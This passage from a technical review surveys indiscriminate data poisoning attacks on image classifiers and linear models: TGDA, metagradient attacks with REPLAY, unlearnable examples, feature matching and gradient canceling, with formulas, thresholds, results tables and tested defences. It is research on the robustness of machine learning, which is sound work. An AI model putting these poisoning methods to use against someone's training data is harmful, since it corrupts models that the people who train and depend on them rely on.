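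The matrix H is far too large to invert or even store for a deep network. The attacker needs only one product, v = H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the validation loss, and he can find it by solving Hv = g. The conjugate gradient method starts with a guess for v and corrects it repeatedly. Each correction requires the product of H and a known vector u, which software can compute by differentiating twice:

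$$Hu=\nabla_\theta\big(u^{\top}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)$$

The computation needed for a correction grows in proportion to the number of parameters rather than its square. However, the method is guaranteed to work only where the loss curves upwards in every direction. A network's training loss usually does not, so the attacker gets an approximate direction for the next step.

Lu and colleagues train a second network, a generator, instead of adjusting the poisoned points directly. The generator takes clean images with their labels and returns altered images. A single pass through it produces all the poisoned points, so the running time does not depend on how many there are. The altered images keep their original labels, which makes this a clean-label attack.

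Before the attack, the generator learns to reproduce its input, so the poisoned images start out as near-copies of clean ones. Without this preparation, the poisoned images looked unlike the originals and did less than half as much damage to a convolutional network. After the attack, the victim trains a network from scratch on the clean and poisoned images.

### Results on the full datasets

Researchers had tested many of the older attacks on only small parts of a dataset, which can make an attack look stronger than it is. When Lu and colleagues used two older methods to attack classifiers of handwritten ones and sevens, the damage shrank as the training set grew, even though ε stayed at 3%.

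They then ran several attacks on all ten digits of MNIST, again with an ε of 3%. The table gives the fall in test accuracy in percentage points. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network | Hours to attack the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 |
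| Min-max with decoy parameters | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |
| Leverage of TGDA | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.37 | – |

The older attacks are nearly as strong as TGDA against logistic regression, but they hardly affect the networks. The back-gradient attack took 90 days of computing to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. The min-max attack even raised the accuracy, presumably because its objective is the combined loss on clean and poisoned data instead of the test loss. When Lu and colleagues gave TGDA the same objective, it failed on the networks in the same way.

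TGDA has a leverage of 0.37 on the convolutional network and about 2.5 times that on logistic regression, which is still below 1. Leverage against linear classifiers differs more between MNIST and the Enron emails, where it reached 7. Much of the apparent robustness of networks in this table may therefore come from the dataset.

The results on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. The next table compares three attacks, again with a poisoning fraction of 3%, on a small convolutional network (69.4% clean accuracy) and on ResNet-18 (95.0% clean accuracy).

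| Attack | Small network: fall in accuracy | Leverage | ResNet-18: fall in accuracy | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| MetaPoison, used indiscriminately | 1.13 | 0.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| TGDA | 4.29 | 1.43 | 5.54 | 1.85 |

On ResNet-18, TGDA's leverage is above 1, which is the maximum on the clean training data for a victim who minimizes mistakes. The deeper network also lost more accuracy than the small one, so depth alone does not protect a victim. To make the attack on ResNet-18 feasible, Lu and colleagues had to simplify it by splitting the data into eight parts and running TGDA separately on each. This took 162 hours on eight GPUs.

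The random seed made little difference to these results, as expected for an indiscriminate attack. Over three runs, the standard deviation of TGDA's damage was at most 0.09 percentage points on either dataset.

Lu and colleagues also tested label flipping with an ε of 100%, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the three-layer network and 0.07 on the convolutional one, a leverage of about 0.001. Their other MNIST tests relabeled a digit y as 10 − y. If they had added one such copy of every image here, each three would have appeared equally often as a three and as a seven, and the network could only have guessed between them. The wrong labels in this test were therefore presumably more scattered, as in the experiments with random label noise.

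### A targeted method used indiscriminately

Lu and colleagues used MetaPoison to test the open question from 2018, whether targeted methods can produce high-leverage indiscriminate attacks. They kept the method's two simulated training steps and 24 networks, but aimed the attack at lowering general accuracy.

MetaPoison worked to some extent as an indiscriminate attack. On ResNet-18, it did 13 times as much damage as label flipping, and its leverage of 0.68 is about seven times that of 50 poisoned images that cause a single error. But it still added less than one percentage point of error for each per cent of poison, and TGDA did 2.7 times as much damage. Lu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that MetaPoison was designed to attack single targets. Its short simulations may also matter, because if two steps are too few to predict how poison will affect the fully trained network,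 averaging over 24 networks cannot fix that.

Gradient matching was the most reliable targeted method on CIFAR-10, so testing it would have been even more informative. Lu and colleagues describe adapting it to imitate the gradient that raises the loss on all the clean data, but leave the experiment to later research.

### Transfer, defences and limits of TGDA

The attacker's advantage in TGDA comes from anticipating how the victim will respond. When Lu and colleagues reversed the order of the players, so that the attacker responded to the victim's current model, the attack lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 0.47 points instead of 1.11. When the victim's model did not retrain during the attack, the poison had almost no effect on the three-layer network.

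TGDA also requires the attacker to know the victim's network. The next table shows how much the poison lowers a different model's accuracy on MNIST, again in percentage points.

| Model used to design the poison | Logistic regression as victim | Three-layer network as victim | Convolutional network as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
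| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison designed against the convolutional network works on all three models. It harms logistic regression more than poison designed against logistic regression does, so the direct attack did not find the strongest poison. If the search misses the strongest poison even on a convex model, it probably does so on the networks too, and the damage in these tables is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

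Filters removed little of the damage. Discarding either the 3% of training points with the highest loss or the 3% with the greatest estimated influence reduced the drop in accuracy on the convolutional network only from 1.11 to 1.10 points. Sever, a defence that looks for training points whose gradients stand out along a shared direction, did slightly better. Such a test should expose poisoned points that all push the parameters the same way. Sever reduced the drop from 1.11 to 0.98 points on the convolutional network and from 1.50 to 1.32 on the three-layer network, a modest change that Lu and colleagues describe as significant.

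They acknowledge that TGDA is too expensive for much deeper networks or for a dataset the size of ImageNet. They would also like an attack to reduce accuracy by far more than ε, as attacks in simpler settings can. Adding more poison does not help much, because the loss of accuracy grows slowly with ε and is far smaller than ε when ε is large. In 2022, attackers therefore still lacked a high-leverage indiscriminate attack on networks.

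### Differentiating through the whole training run

Engstrom and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. They treat training as one long computation that turns a dataset into a trained network, and they compute its exact derivative, the **metagradient**. Let s_t be the state of training after t steps, which includes the parameters and anything else the optimizer remembers. Each step computes s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, D_p), and L_val is the validation loss after the last step T. The chain rule gives

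$$\frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{dD_p}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,D_p)}{\partial D_p},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial s_t}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,D_p)}{\partial s_t}$$

The right-hand equation traces the effect on the validation loss back from the end of training to the beginning. The sum combines the poison's direct contributions at each step. Muñoz-González and colleagues used the same principle in the back-gradient attack, but their experiments covered at most 200 training steps. Engstrom and colleagues report that their method can handle thousands of steps and networks with billions of parameters.

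The calculation needs the training states in reverse order, and saving all of them takes too much memory. The back-gradient attack undoes the steps instead, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that ordinary optimizers are not reversible and that numerical errors accumulate even in those that are. Their algorithm, **REPLAY**, recomputes earlier states by running parts of the training again:

1. It divides the training run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each.
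2. It enters the last segment, divides it into k smaller ones, and continues in this way until it has k consecutive states in memory.
3. It carries the derivative back through these states, deletes them, and moves to the segment before.

For a run with n states, this takes memory for about k log_k n states and computation equal to about log_k n additional training runs. With 1,024 states and k = 4, for instance, the computer stores at most 20 states at a time and does the equivalent of five additional training runs. The replayed steps must match the original ones exactly, so the data order and all other random choices must stay fixed within one calculation.

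### Why an exact derivative may be useless

Even an exact metagradient may not help the attacker. When Engstrom and colleagues computed it for standard network training, the values were often infinite and generally useless for improving the poison, because training on a non-convex loss is so sensitive that runs diverge from one another. If a tiny change to one poisoned image sends training towards a different minimum, the derivative is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

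The function z + 0.01 sin(1000z) illustrates the problem. It rises steadily with z, apart from ripples too small to matter, but its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000z), swings between −9 and 11. An attacker who follows this derivative to increase the function will often move in the wrong direction, even though the derivative is correct at every point.

The attacker therefore needs a training procedure whose outcome changes smoothly with the data. To measure this, Engstrom and colleagues add a random disturbance to 1,000 training images. They train three networks, with the disturbance at strengths 0, h and 2h, and compare the resulting parameters θ₀, θ_h and θ_2h. Their measure, **metasmoothness**, is

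$$\hat S=\sum_j \frac{d_j}{\sum_i d_i}\;\operatorname{sign}\big(\theta_{h,j}-\theta_{0,j}\big)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\theta_{2h,j}-\theta_{h,j}\big),\qquad d_j=\big|\theta_{2h,j}-\theta_{0,j}\big|$$

where j runs over the parameters. If each parameter keeps moving in the same direction as the disturbance grows, the score is 1. If the directions of the two movements are unrelated, it is close to 0. Parameters that change more in total count for more.

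Standard training procedures scored poorly. Engstrom and colleagues improved the score with a few changes to the network's design, such as making it wider, scaling down its final outputs and rescaling activations before each nonlinear function rather than after. The changes reduced accuracy only slightly. Attacks on the smoother procedures raised the validation loss much more, so the score predicts whether an attacker can use metagradients.

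None of these changes makes the loss convex. The attack can work even if the network reaches a different minimum with every seed, as long as small changes to the poison have gradual effects when the seed stays the same. An attacker who can calculate the direction in which the poison moves the outcome doesn't need to know which minimum training will reach. The obstacle that Koh and colleagues attributed to non-convexity is therefore narrower than they suggested.

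### The metagradient attack on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, and let the attacker replace 1,000 of the training images. That left 39,000 clean ones, so ε is 1,000/39,000, or 2.6%. The victim trained a ResNet-9, a nine-layer network. The attacker knew the training procedure and the training data, but not the test set.

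The poisoned images start as unmodified training images. In every round, the attacker computes the metagradient for a batch of validation images and changes the poison slightly in the direction that raises their loss. The attacker can change labels as well as pixels, and can split a label among several classes. The only restriction is that pixel values must be valid. This attacker has more control over labels than the one in TGDA, which leaves them unchanged.

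Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network achieves with clean data. The leverage is 14/2.6, or about 5.5, not far below the values for linear classifiers on the Enron emails. Each poisoned image caused 1.4 additional test errors, compared with 1.75 per poisoned email on Enron.

A victim would not normally use a training procedure that the attacker had made smooth, so Engstrom and colleagues added the poison to the training data of a corresponding standard network. The network's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a leverage of 4.0 and almost three quarters of the damage done to the smoothed network. An attacker can thus design poison on a smoothed copy of the victim's network and use it against the standard version.

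The evidence on reliability is encouraging for the attacker but incomplete. In every round, Engstrom and colleagues trained a new network from a random starting point, with the training data in a new random order, and measured its test accuracy before updating the poison. Each accuracy figure therefore comes from a seed that had not yet been used to design the poison. Changing the seed every round should also keep the poison from depending on a single run, much as MetaPoison does by using 24 networks. However, Engstrom and colleagues did not retrain repeatedly on the finished poison or report how much the damage varied.

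The claim of an order-of-magnitude improvement depends on the baseline that Engstrom and colleagues chose. They compared their attack with gradient canceling, in which the attacker picks a bad model in advance and looks for poison that makes training stop at that model. Gradient canceling lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in their test. Earlier work had reported larger drops for it, but without restricting the poisoned images to valid pixel values, a limit that Engstrom and colleagues imposed. Their comparison left out TGDA, which has a leverage of 1.85 on ResNet-18. The metagradient attack is about three times as strong as TGDA, though the networks, the training procedures and the attackers' freedom to change labels all differ.

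The experiment also covers a narrow set of conditions. It uses one dataset and a short training run, which lasts 12 passes through the data according to the main text and 18 according to the appendix. The victim applies no filter, although the poisoned images may be easy to find because the attacker can change their labels. The standard network resembles the one the attacker planned for, so the result does not show how well the poison would transfer to a very different architecture.

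Even so, a high-leverage indiscriminate attack on a network trained from scratch is possible, at least for an attacker who knows the training procedure. The result also suggests that a convolutional network resisted the back-gradient attack in 2017 in large part because the attack was weakly optimized, although the two experiments used different datasets.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) explores another way to exploit the path of training, in networks whose units can, in theory, be switched off permanently by a single extreme point. In experiments on MNIST, specially designed samples reduced accuracy without any control over the order of training, and the loss was still substantial after five passes through the data. But under some conditions, accuracy recovered sharply in the third pass and ended close to normal. Five passes are too few to establish whether the damage in the other conditions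 is permanent.

### Unlearnable examples

An attacker who can alter the entire training set can do far more damage than any of these attacks. Researchers call images altered for this purpose **unlearnable examples**. The intended use is often protective, for instance to stop others from training a network on photographs that someone has published. In a common method, error-minimizing noise, the attacker adds to each image a faint pattern that makes its correct label easier to predict:

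$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

where δ_i is the small change to image i. Attacker and victim both minimize the loss here, so the problem is much easier to solve than the usual one, in which they pull in opposite directions. The network learns to recognize the patterns instead of the contents of the images. Ordinary test images lack the patterns, and the network fails on them.

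Lu and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, altering different shares of CIFAR-10. The poisoning fraction in the table is the ratio of altered to clean images.

| Altered share of the training set | ε | Test accuracy | Fall in percentage points | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 94.95% | – | – |
| 20% | 25% | 94.38% | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 67% | 93.10% | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 150% | 91.90% | 3.05 | 0.02 |
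| 80% | 400% | 86.85% | 8.10 | 0.02 |
| 100% | no clean images | 19.93% | 75.02 | 0 |

When every image is altered, accuracy drops almost to 10%, the level of guessing. But if a fifth of the images remain clean, the network still classifies 87% of the test set correctly. Even this loss may not be due to the altered images, because a network trained on the clean fifth alone would also do worse than one trained on the full dataset. The leverage in the last row is zero by definition, because ε is infinite when there are no clean images.

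A model with two inputs illustrates why a few clean images make such a difference. It predicts the sign of wx + vb, where x is the content of an image and b is the added pattern. If x is +1 or −1, matching the label, and the attacker sets b to ten times the label, then every pair of weights with w + 10v = 1 fits the altered data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero reaches the pair closest to zero, which has w = 1/101. On a clean image, where b = 0, the model's output is then only about 0.01 or −0.01, so a small disturbance could reverse the prediction. Clean training images also have b = 0, so only w = 1 fits them perfectly. Once the training data include such images, the best solution is w = 1 and v = 0, however many altered images there are.

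The altered images let a network predict the label without using the content, but the content still matches the label. They are therefore harmless when the network needs to learn the content to classify other images. With an ε of 3%, error-minimizing noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.19 points, about as much as label flipping. The other attacks need different images because they have to counteract the clean data.

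*Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) gives a different explanation for CUDA, a method that passes the images of each class through a filter. Training on the filtered images moves the parameters in a direction that is not the steepest descent for clean images, so each small step leaves the clean loss higher than a step of clean training would. This explains why the clean loss falls more slowly, but it would still fall, so the argument does not by itself explain near-total failure. The argument fits the finding for partly altered data, because any clean images in the training set contribute their own gradient to every step.

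### Attacks on pre-trained feature extractors

If unlearnable examples work by keeping a network from learning the content of images, they should do less harm to a network that has already learned it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, confirmed this with networks that had learned their features from unlabeled images. When every CIFAR-10 training image contained error-minimizing noise, accuracy fell by 75 percentage points for networks trained from random parameters. It fell by 26 points when the victim started from features learned on clean CIFAR-10 images and retrained every layer, and by 8 points when the victim froze those features and trained only a last layer.

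Freezing the features also makes the victim's training loss convex, so the attacker can use the methods for linear classifiers again. The attacker adds poisoned images to the labelled data, and the victim trains a last layer on the frozen features. Lu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 classification, using features learned either from CIFAR-10 itself or from ImageNet. The table gives results for 1,500 poisoned images (ε = 3%).

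| Attack | CIFAR-10 features: fall in accuracy | Leverage | ImageNet features: fall in accuracy | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient canceling, unrestricted images | 29.5 | 9.8 | 39.4 | 13.1 |
| Gradient canceling, restricted images | 2.5 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| TGDA, restricted images | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.6 | 12.2 | 43.0 | 14.3 |
| Feature matching | 6.3 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 7.2 |
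| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | – | – | 7.2 | 2.4 |

The high leverage in the first row comes from images that any basic filter would reject. Their values are about 100 times as large as normal for the CIFAR-10 features and 290 times for the ImageNet features, and they look like noise. The one-weight model also required poisoned points more than 33 times as far out as the clean ones. When the attacker had to keep the images within the normal range and similar to real ones, leverage fell to about 1.

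The fourth row describes a hypothetical attacker who can insert features into the training data without producing images for them. This attacker does enormous damage, so the last layer itself is highly vulnerable. The hard part is finding ordinary-looking images with the required features.

For this step, Lu and colleagues adapted feature collision, the targeted attack of Shafahi and colleagues. Their method, **feature matching**, first computes the poisoned features ζ that would lead the victim to a bad last layer. It then searches for a matching image in the same way as feature collision, with ζ in place of the target's features. Each poisoned image has its own ζ, and together the images reduce accuracy across the whole test set. To make the search easier, the attacker starts from the training image whose features are closest to ζ.

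This is the clearest case of a targeted method becoming part of an indiscriminate attack. With the CIFAR-10 features, it more than doubled the leverage of the restricted attacks, to 2.1, using images with values in the normal range. The much higher leverage for ImageNet features is misleading because about 12% of the poisoned images had abnormally large values. When Lu and colleagues removed those images, two thirds of the damage disappeared. The remaining leverage of 2.4 was higher than that of the other restricted attacks. After a similar removal, the method also reached a leverage of 2.1 on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network.

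All of these evaluations used the same random seed, which matters little when the victim's loss is convex.

Lu and colleagues were surprised that images with the required features were so hard to produce, since tiny changes to an image can greatly alter a network's features. Feature collision also succeeds easily on frozen networks. One likely reason for the difference is that a targeted attacker copies the features of a real image, so he knows that some image has them. An indiscriminate attacker calculates the features that would ruin the last layer, and there may be no ordinary image that produces them. In the experiments, a small number of normal-looking images never led the victim to exactly the last layer the attacker had chosen.

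## Which models a given amount of poison can produce

Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA) did little damage to neural networks, either because its search was poor or because no poison of that size could do much more. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) investigated whether such a limit exists in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* by studying which parameters a given amount of poison can make a victim model learn.

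### Overwriting the parameters directly

The analysis began with **parameter corruption**, in which an attacker ignores the data and directly changes the trained model's parameters in a direction that raises the loss. The attacker has a limit on the relative change, which is the length of the change divided by the length of the clean parameters. The table compares the resulting fall in MNIST accuracy, in percentage points, with the fall caused by TGDA at an ε of 3%.

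| Model | Relative change caused by TGDA | Fall from TGDA | Fall from overwriting, relative change 0.5 | Fall from overwriting, relative change 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.45 | 2.79 | 22.55 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network | 0.55 | 1.50 | 20.03 | 66.90 |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 | 1.11 | 24.78 | 86.15 |

The poison moved the convolutional network's parameters further than overwriting by 0.5 did, but cost about a twentieth as much accuracy.

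However, the size of a parameter change only roughly predicts its harm. Random changes of relative size 0.1 lowered the same network's accuracy by 27 points, while gradient-based changes of that size lowered it by 0.44 points. Training finds parameters that fit the data, and with 3% poison about 97% of the data are clean. Most harmful changes are therefore hard to produce by training, even though they are easy to make by editing the parameters directly.

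### Reachable parameters

Let w be the attacker's decoy parameters. Let g(μ) be the average gradient of the loss at w over the clean points, and g(ν) the average over the poisoned points. Lu and colleagues call w reachable at poisoning fraction ε if some permitted set of poisoned points satisfies

$$g(\mu)+\varepsilon\,g(\nu)=0$$

This is the condition behind the KKT attack on linear classifiers, extended to any loss. It requires only a zero gradient, because there is no simple way to check that w is the global minimum of a non-convex loss.

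If an attacker can reach parameters w with some amount of poison, he can also reach them with more, by filling the larger set with a suitable mixture of his earlier points and copies of clean ones. Each w therefore has a threshold τ, the poisoning fraction below which it is unreachable, though for some w no amount of poison is enough.

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) studies how few training examples are needed to teach a linear model a given set of parameters when there is no clean data. A poisoner has to teach the model the chosen parameters while the clean data pulls it toward different ones.

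### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression has the loss log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx)), with labels y of +1 and −1. Write t = y wᵀx, which is positive when w classifies the point correctly. The gradient for one point is −yx/(1 + eᵗ), and its inner product with w is

$$\langle w,\,g(x,y)\rangle=-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}$$

The sign shows whether longer or shorter weights would fit the point better. A misclassified point gives a positive value, with no upper limit, so shrinking w would reduce its loss. A correctly classified point gives a negative value, so lengthening w would reduce its loss, but only weakly. The quantity t/(1 + eᵗ) rises from 0 at t = 0 to a peak at t ≈ 1.28 and then falls, because a point the model already classifies confidently has almost no gradient.

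The height of the peak is W(1/e) ≈ 0.28. Here W is the Lambert function, which gives the number satisfying W(z)·exp(W(z)) = z. The average over the poisoned points can therefore never be below −0.28, wherever the attacker places them. To cancel a positive inner product from the clean points, he needs 0.28ε ≥ ⟨w, g(μ)⟩, and so

$$\tau=\max\left(\frac{\langle w,\,g(\mu)\rangle}{W(1/e)},\;0\right)$$

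If the inner product is 0.014, for instance, τ is 0.014/0.28, or 5%. No poisoned set with an ε below 5% can make w the minimum. Lu and colleagues also proved that when inputs are unrestricted, an attacker whose ε exceeds τ can always reach w. Computing τ takes one pass through the clean data and no training.

The one-weight model illustrates what the threshold does not determine. Its clean points lie at 1 and −1, and any negative weight misclassifies all of them. The values below are for the logistic loss.

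| Weight | Error on clean points | τ | Distance of poisoned points when ε = τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100% | 633% | 0.6 |
| −0.1 | 100% | 19% | 13 |
| −0.01 | 100% | 1.8% | 128 |

All three weights give the same predictions, but an attacker needs far less poison to produce a smaller weight, provided they can place the poison far enough away. At a weight of −0.01, the leverage would be about 55.

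Lu and colleagues describe the same effect in an example with three training points. Doubling the parameters of the clean model leaves every prediction unchanged, but an attack needs at least 67% poison to reach the doubled parameters. An attack with 52% poison failed to reach them, but succeeded after Lu and colleagues divided them by 1.1, which lowered τ to 51%. An attacker who wants errors needs to teach only the decision boundary, which *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* treats as a separate goal from teaching exact parameters.

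### Regression, several classes and neural networks

Least-squares regression has no threshold. With the loss ½(y − wᵀx)², a point's gradient is (wᵀx − y)x. The attacker chooses y as well as x, so he can make the factor in brackets as large as he likes, with either sign. For any ε above zero, he can reach w by putting all of the poison at

$$x=g(\mu),\qquad y=w^{\top}x+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

because each point then has gradient −g(μ)/ε. In an experiment on synthetic data, Lu and colleagues reached the same decoy at every ε they tried. With less poison, the points had to lie further from the clean data.

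The result depends on a free choice of y. If the victim fits labels of +1 and −1 with the squared loss, the inner product for a poisoned point is t² − t, which is never below −1/4, so a threshold exists again.

A trainer might try to restrict which models poisoners can produce by limiting the influence of unusual gradients. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) shows that this defense can fail for linear models with very many features. If the honest inputs have no preferred direction, poisoners can impose any parameters they choose once the number of features reaches 169/ε², where ε is the poisoned fraction of the data. For 1% poison, that is about 1.7 million features. In linear regression, poisoners can draw their inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and label them with the chosen model's outputs, so the inputs themselves do not stand out.

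For classifiers with c classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, W((c − 1)/e) replaces W(1/e) in the formula. The new value is about 1.1 for ten classes and 3.1 for 200, so the threshold is lower. It also guarantees less, because parameters below the threshold are unreachable but those above it may be too.

The calculation for linear classifiers also applies to neural networks, which usually end in a linear layer. The gradient of the whole network can be zero only if the gradient of this layer is zero, so the same calculation works with the network's features in place of the inputs. It assumes cross-entropy loss and training that ends at a zero gradient, but the loss doesn't have to be convex. Even above the threshold, the attacker must also cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers, using actual images instead of freely chosen features.

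### Gradient canceling

In **gradient canceling**, Lu and colleagues fix the decoy w and adjust the poisoned points (x_j, y_j) by gradient descent to minimize what remains of the gradient:

$$\min_{D_p}\;\frac12\,\Big\|\,g(\mu)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{\varepsilon n}\nabla_w\ell(w;x_j,y_j)\Big\|^2$$

where n is the number of clean points. Unlike the KKT attack, gradient canceling works with any differentiable loss, though without a guarantee of finding the best points. The attacker still does not have to train a model while he designs the poison. The poisoned points start as copies of clean images and keep their labels.

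The other main change is the source of the decoys. Koh and colleagues obtained theirs by training on mislabeled data, which has little effect on neural networks. Lu and colleagues used parameter corruption instead. A larger change to the parameters makes the decoy more harmful but also raises τ, so the attacker has to balance harm against τ.

The table lists how many percentage points accuracy fell after victim models trained from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. The last column gives the leverage at an ε of 3%.

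| Model and dataset | Decoy itself | τ | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% | ε = τ | Leverage at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 115% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 | 7.7 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 248% | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 98% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 129% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 4.6 |
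| ResNet-34, Tiny ImageNet | 24.77 | 108% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 4.4 |

At 3%, gradient canceling did nearly nine times as much damage as TGDA to the convolutional network and 2.5 times as much to ResNet-18. TGDA's weak results were therefore due at least partly to poor optimization.

Lu and colleagues also tested gradient matching as an indiscriminate attack, an experiment their 2022 paper had left open. With 3% poison, gradient matching lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 6.01 points, a leverage of 2.0. This was slightly more than TGDA and less than half as much as gradient canceling. Gradient matching aligns only the directions of gradients, but canceling a gradient also requires the right length.

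These figures come from images whose pixel values may lie outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean ones, the damage at 3% poison fell from about 23 to 11.28 points for logistic regression, from 6.10 to 3.25 for the three-layer network and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional network. With clipping, leverage was 1.1 on the three-layer network and 2.0 on the convolutional one. The restriction seems to matter even more on CIFAR-10, where gradient canceling with valid pixels lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' network by less than one point.

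Clipping made the poison harder to filter out. Sever, the filter that looks for unusual gradients, reduced the convolutional network's loss of accuracy from 9.55 to 5.55 points with unclipped images, but only from 5.87 to 4.36 with clipped ones. Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, reduced the network's loss from 2.77 to 1.66 points with 0.8% poison. But splitting the data into 1,200 parts lowered accuracy by 3.6 points even without poison, more than the attack did.

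### How well the threshold predicts damage

On small problems, τ predicted the outcome well. Lu and colleagues tested logistic regression on 200 points in two dimensions, with decoys that misclassify everything. Gradient canceling reduced accuracy from 100% to zero only when ε reached τ. Results were similar for synthetic data with ten features and for handwritten ones and sevens, but the attack matched the theory less closely as the number of features grew. They attributed this to the optimization becoming harder.

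For the larger models, an amount of poison equal to τ caused 92% to 98% of the damage done by the decoy itself. As the theory predicts, the remaining gradient in the MNIST experiments did not shrink to zero when the amount of poison was below τ.

But the attacker can do harm without reaching the decoy, as Koh and colleagues had already found for linear classifiers. With 3% poison, far below every τ in the table, the attack caused 63% of the decoy's damage on ResNet-18 and 39% on the convolutional network. The damage increases gradually with the amount of poison, although training can stop exactly at w only once that amount reaches τ.

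The values of τ in the table are also higher than the thresholds the theorem proves. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the formula for two classes because it predicted success better. The proven thresholds are about four times lower for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 11 times lower for Tiny ImageNet, so 10% poison was about enough to satisfy the proven condition for ResNet-34.

Another of their experiments shows the difference. They took the logistic regression parameters that TGDA had produced with an ε of 100% and used them as a decoy, for which they list a τ of 233%. If 233% were a true lower limit, exact training on TGDA's poison could not have produced these parameters. The ten-class formula gives about 59%, which is consistent with TGDA having produced them at 100%.

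Halving the decoy parameters lowers τ without changing a linear classifier's predictions, which allows a further test of whether lower thresholds go with stronger attacks. They did. For logistic regression, τ fell from 115% to 54%, and the damage from 3% poison rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points, a leverage of almost 15. For the convolutional network, the damage rose only from 9.55 to 12.03 points. But with an ε of 100%, the attack using the halved decoy did 79.55 points of damage to logistic regression, more than the 70.87 points the decoy itself would cause, so the victim must have learned some other harmful model.

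*Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) presents the theory as a response to neural networks being more robust than linear models. The thresholds in the table alone do not explain that difference. The convolutional network has a lower τ than logistic regression, yet 3% poison did less than half as much damage to it. Its decoy was also much less harmful to begin with, so the comparison reflects the choice of decoys as well as the models.

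### A guarantee for convex losses

Gradient canceling can fail to reach a decoy even when enough poison is available, because its search may get stuck. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, developed an attack that avoids this problem when the loss is convex. It repeats three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison found so far.
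2. He finds the permitted point on which this model's loss exceeds the decoy's loss by the most.
3. He adds that point to the poison.

Every added point favours the decoy over the current model. The decoy's disadvantage on the clean data is fixed, so as the points accumulate, they eventually outweigh it. After T points, the largest remaining difference in loss between the trained model and the decoy is at most

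$$\frac{\alpha(T)+L(w;D_c)-L(w_c;D_c)}{\gamma\,T}$$

Here L is the total loss rather than the average, w_c is the clean parameters, and γ is a constant for the given decoy and task. With suitable regularization and a loss that does not change too abruptly, α(T) grows only as fast as log T, so the difference shrinks to zero. The decoy must be a model that training on some dataset could produce. A decoy with a low loss on the clean data needs less poison, which supports the rule Koh and colleagues used to choose their decoys.

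The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the number of poisoned points. Leaving out regularization, for any other model w′ the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{L(w;D_c)-L(w';D_c)}{\max_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\ell(w';x,y)-\ell(w;x,y)\big]}$$

points, where F is the set of permitted points. If w has a total clean loss 500 higher than w′, and no permitted point can favour w by more than 10, then 49 points are too few, because training would still prefer w′. Unlike τ, this limit takes restrictions on the inputs into account. It assumes that the victim finds the global minimum, so it does not carry over to neural networks.

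Suya and colleagues calculated the limit for the support vector machines their attack produced. The table adds each attack's leverage and the highest leverage possible for any attack that produces the same model.

| Dataset and decoy error | Points used | Lower limit | Leverage of the attack | Highest possible leverage for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 5% | 1,737 | 874 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
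| MNIST 1–7, 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
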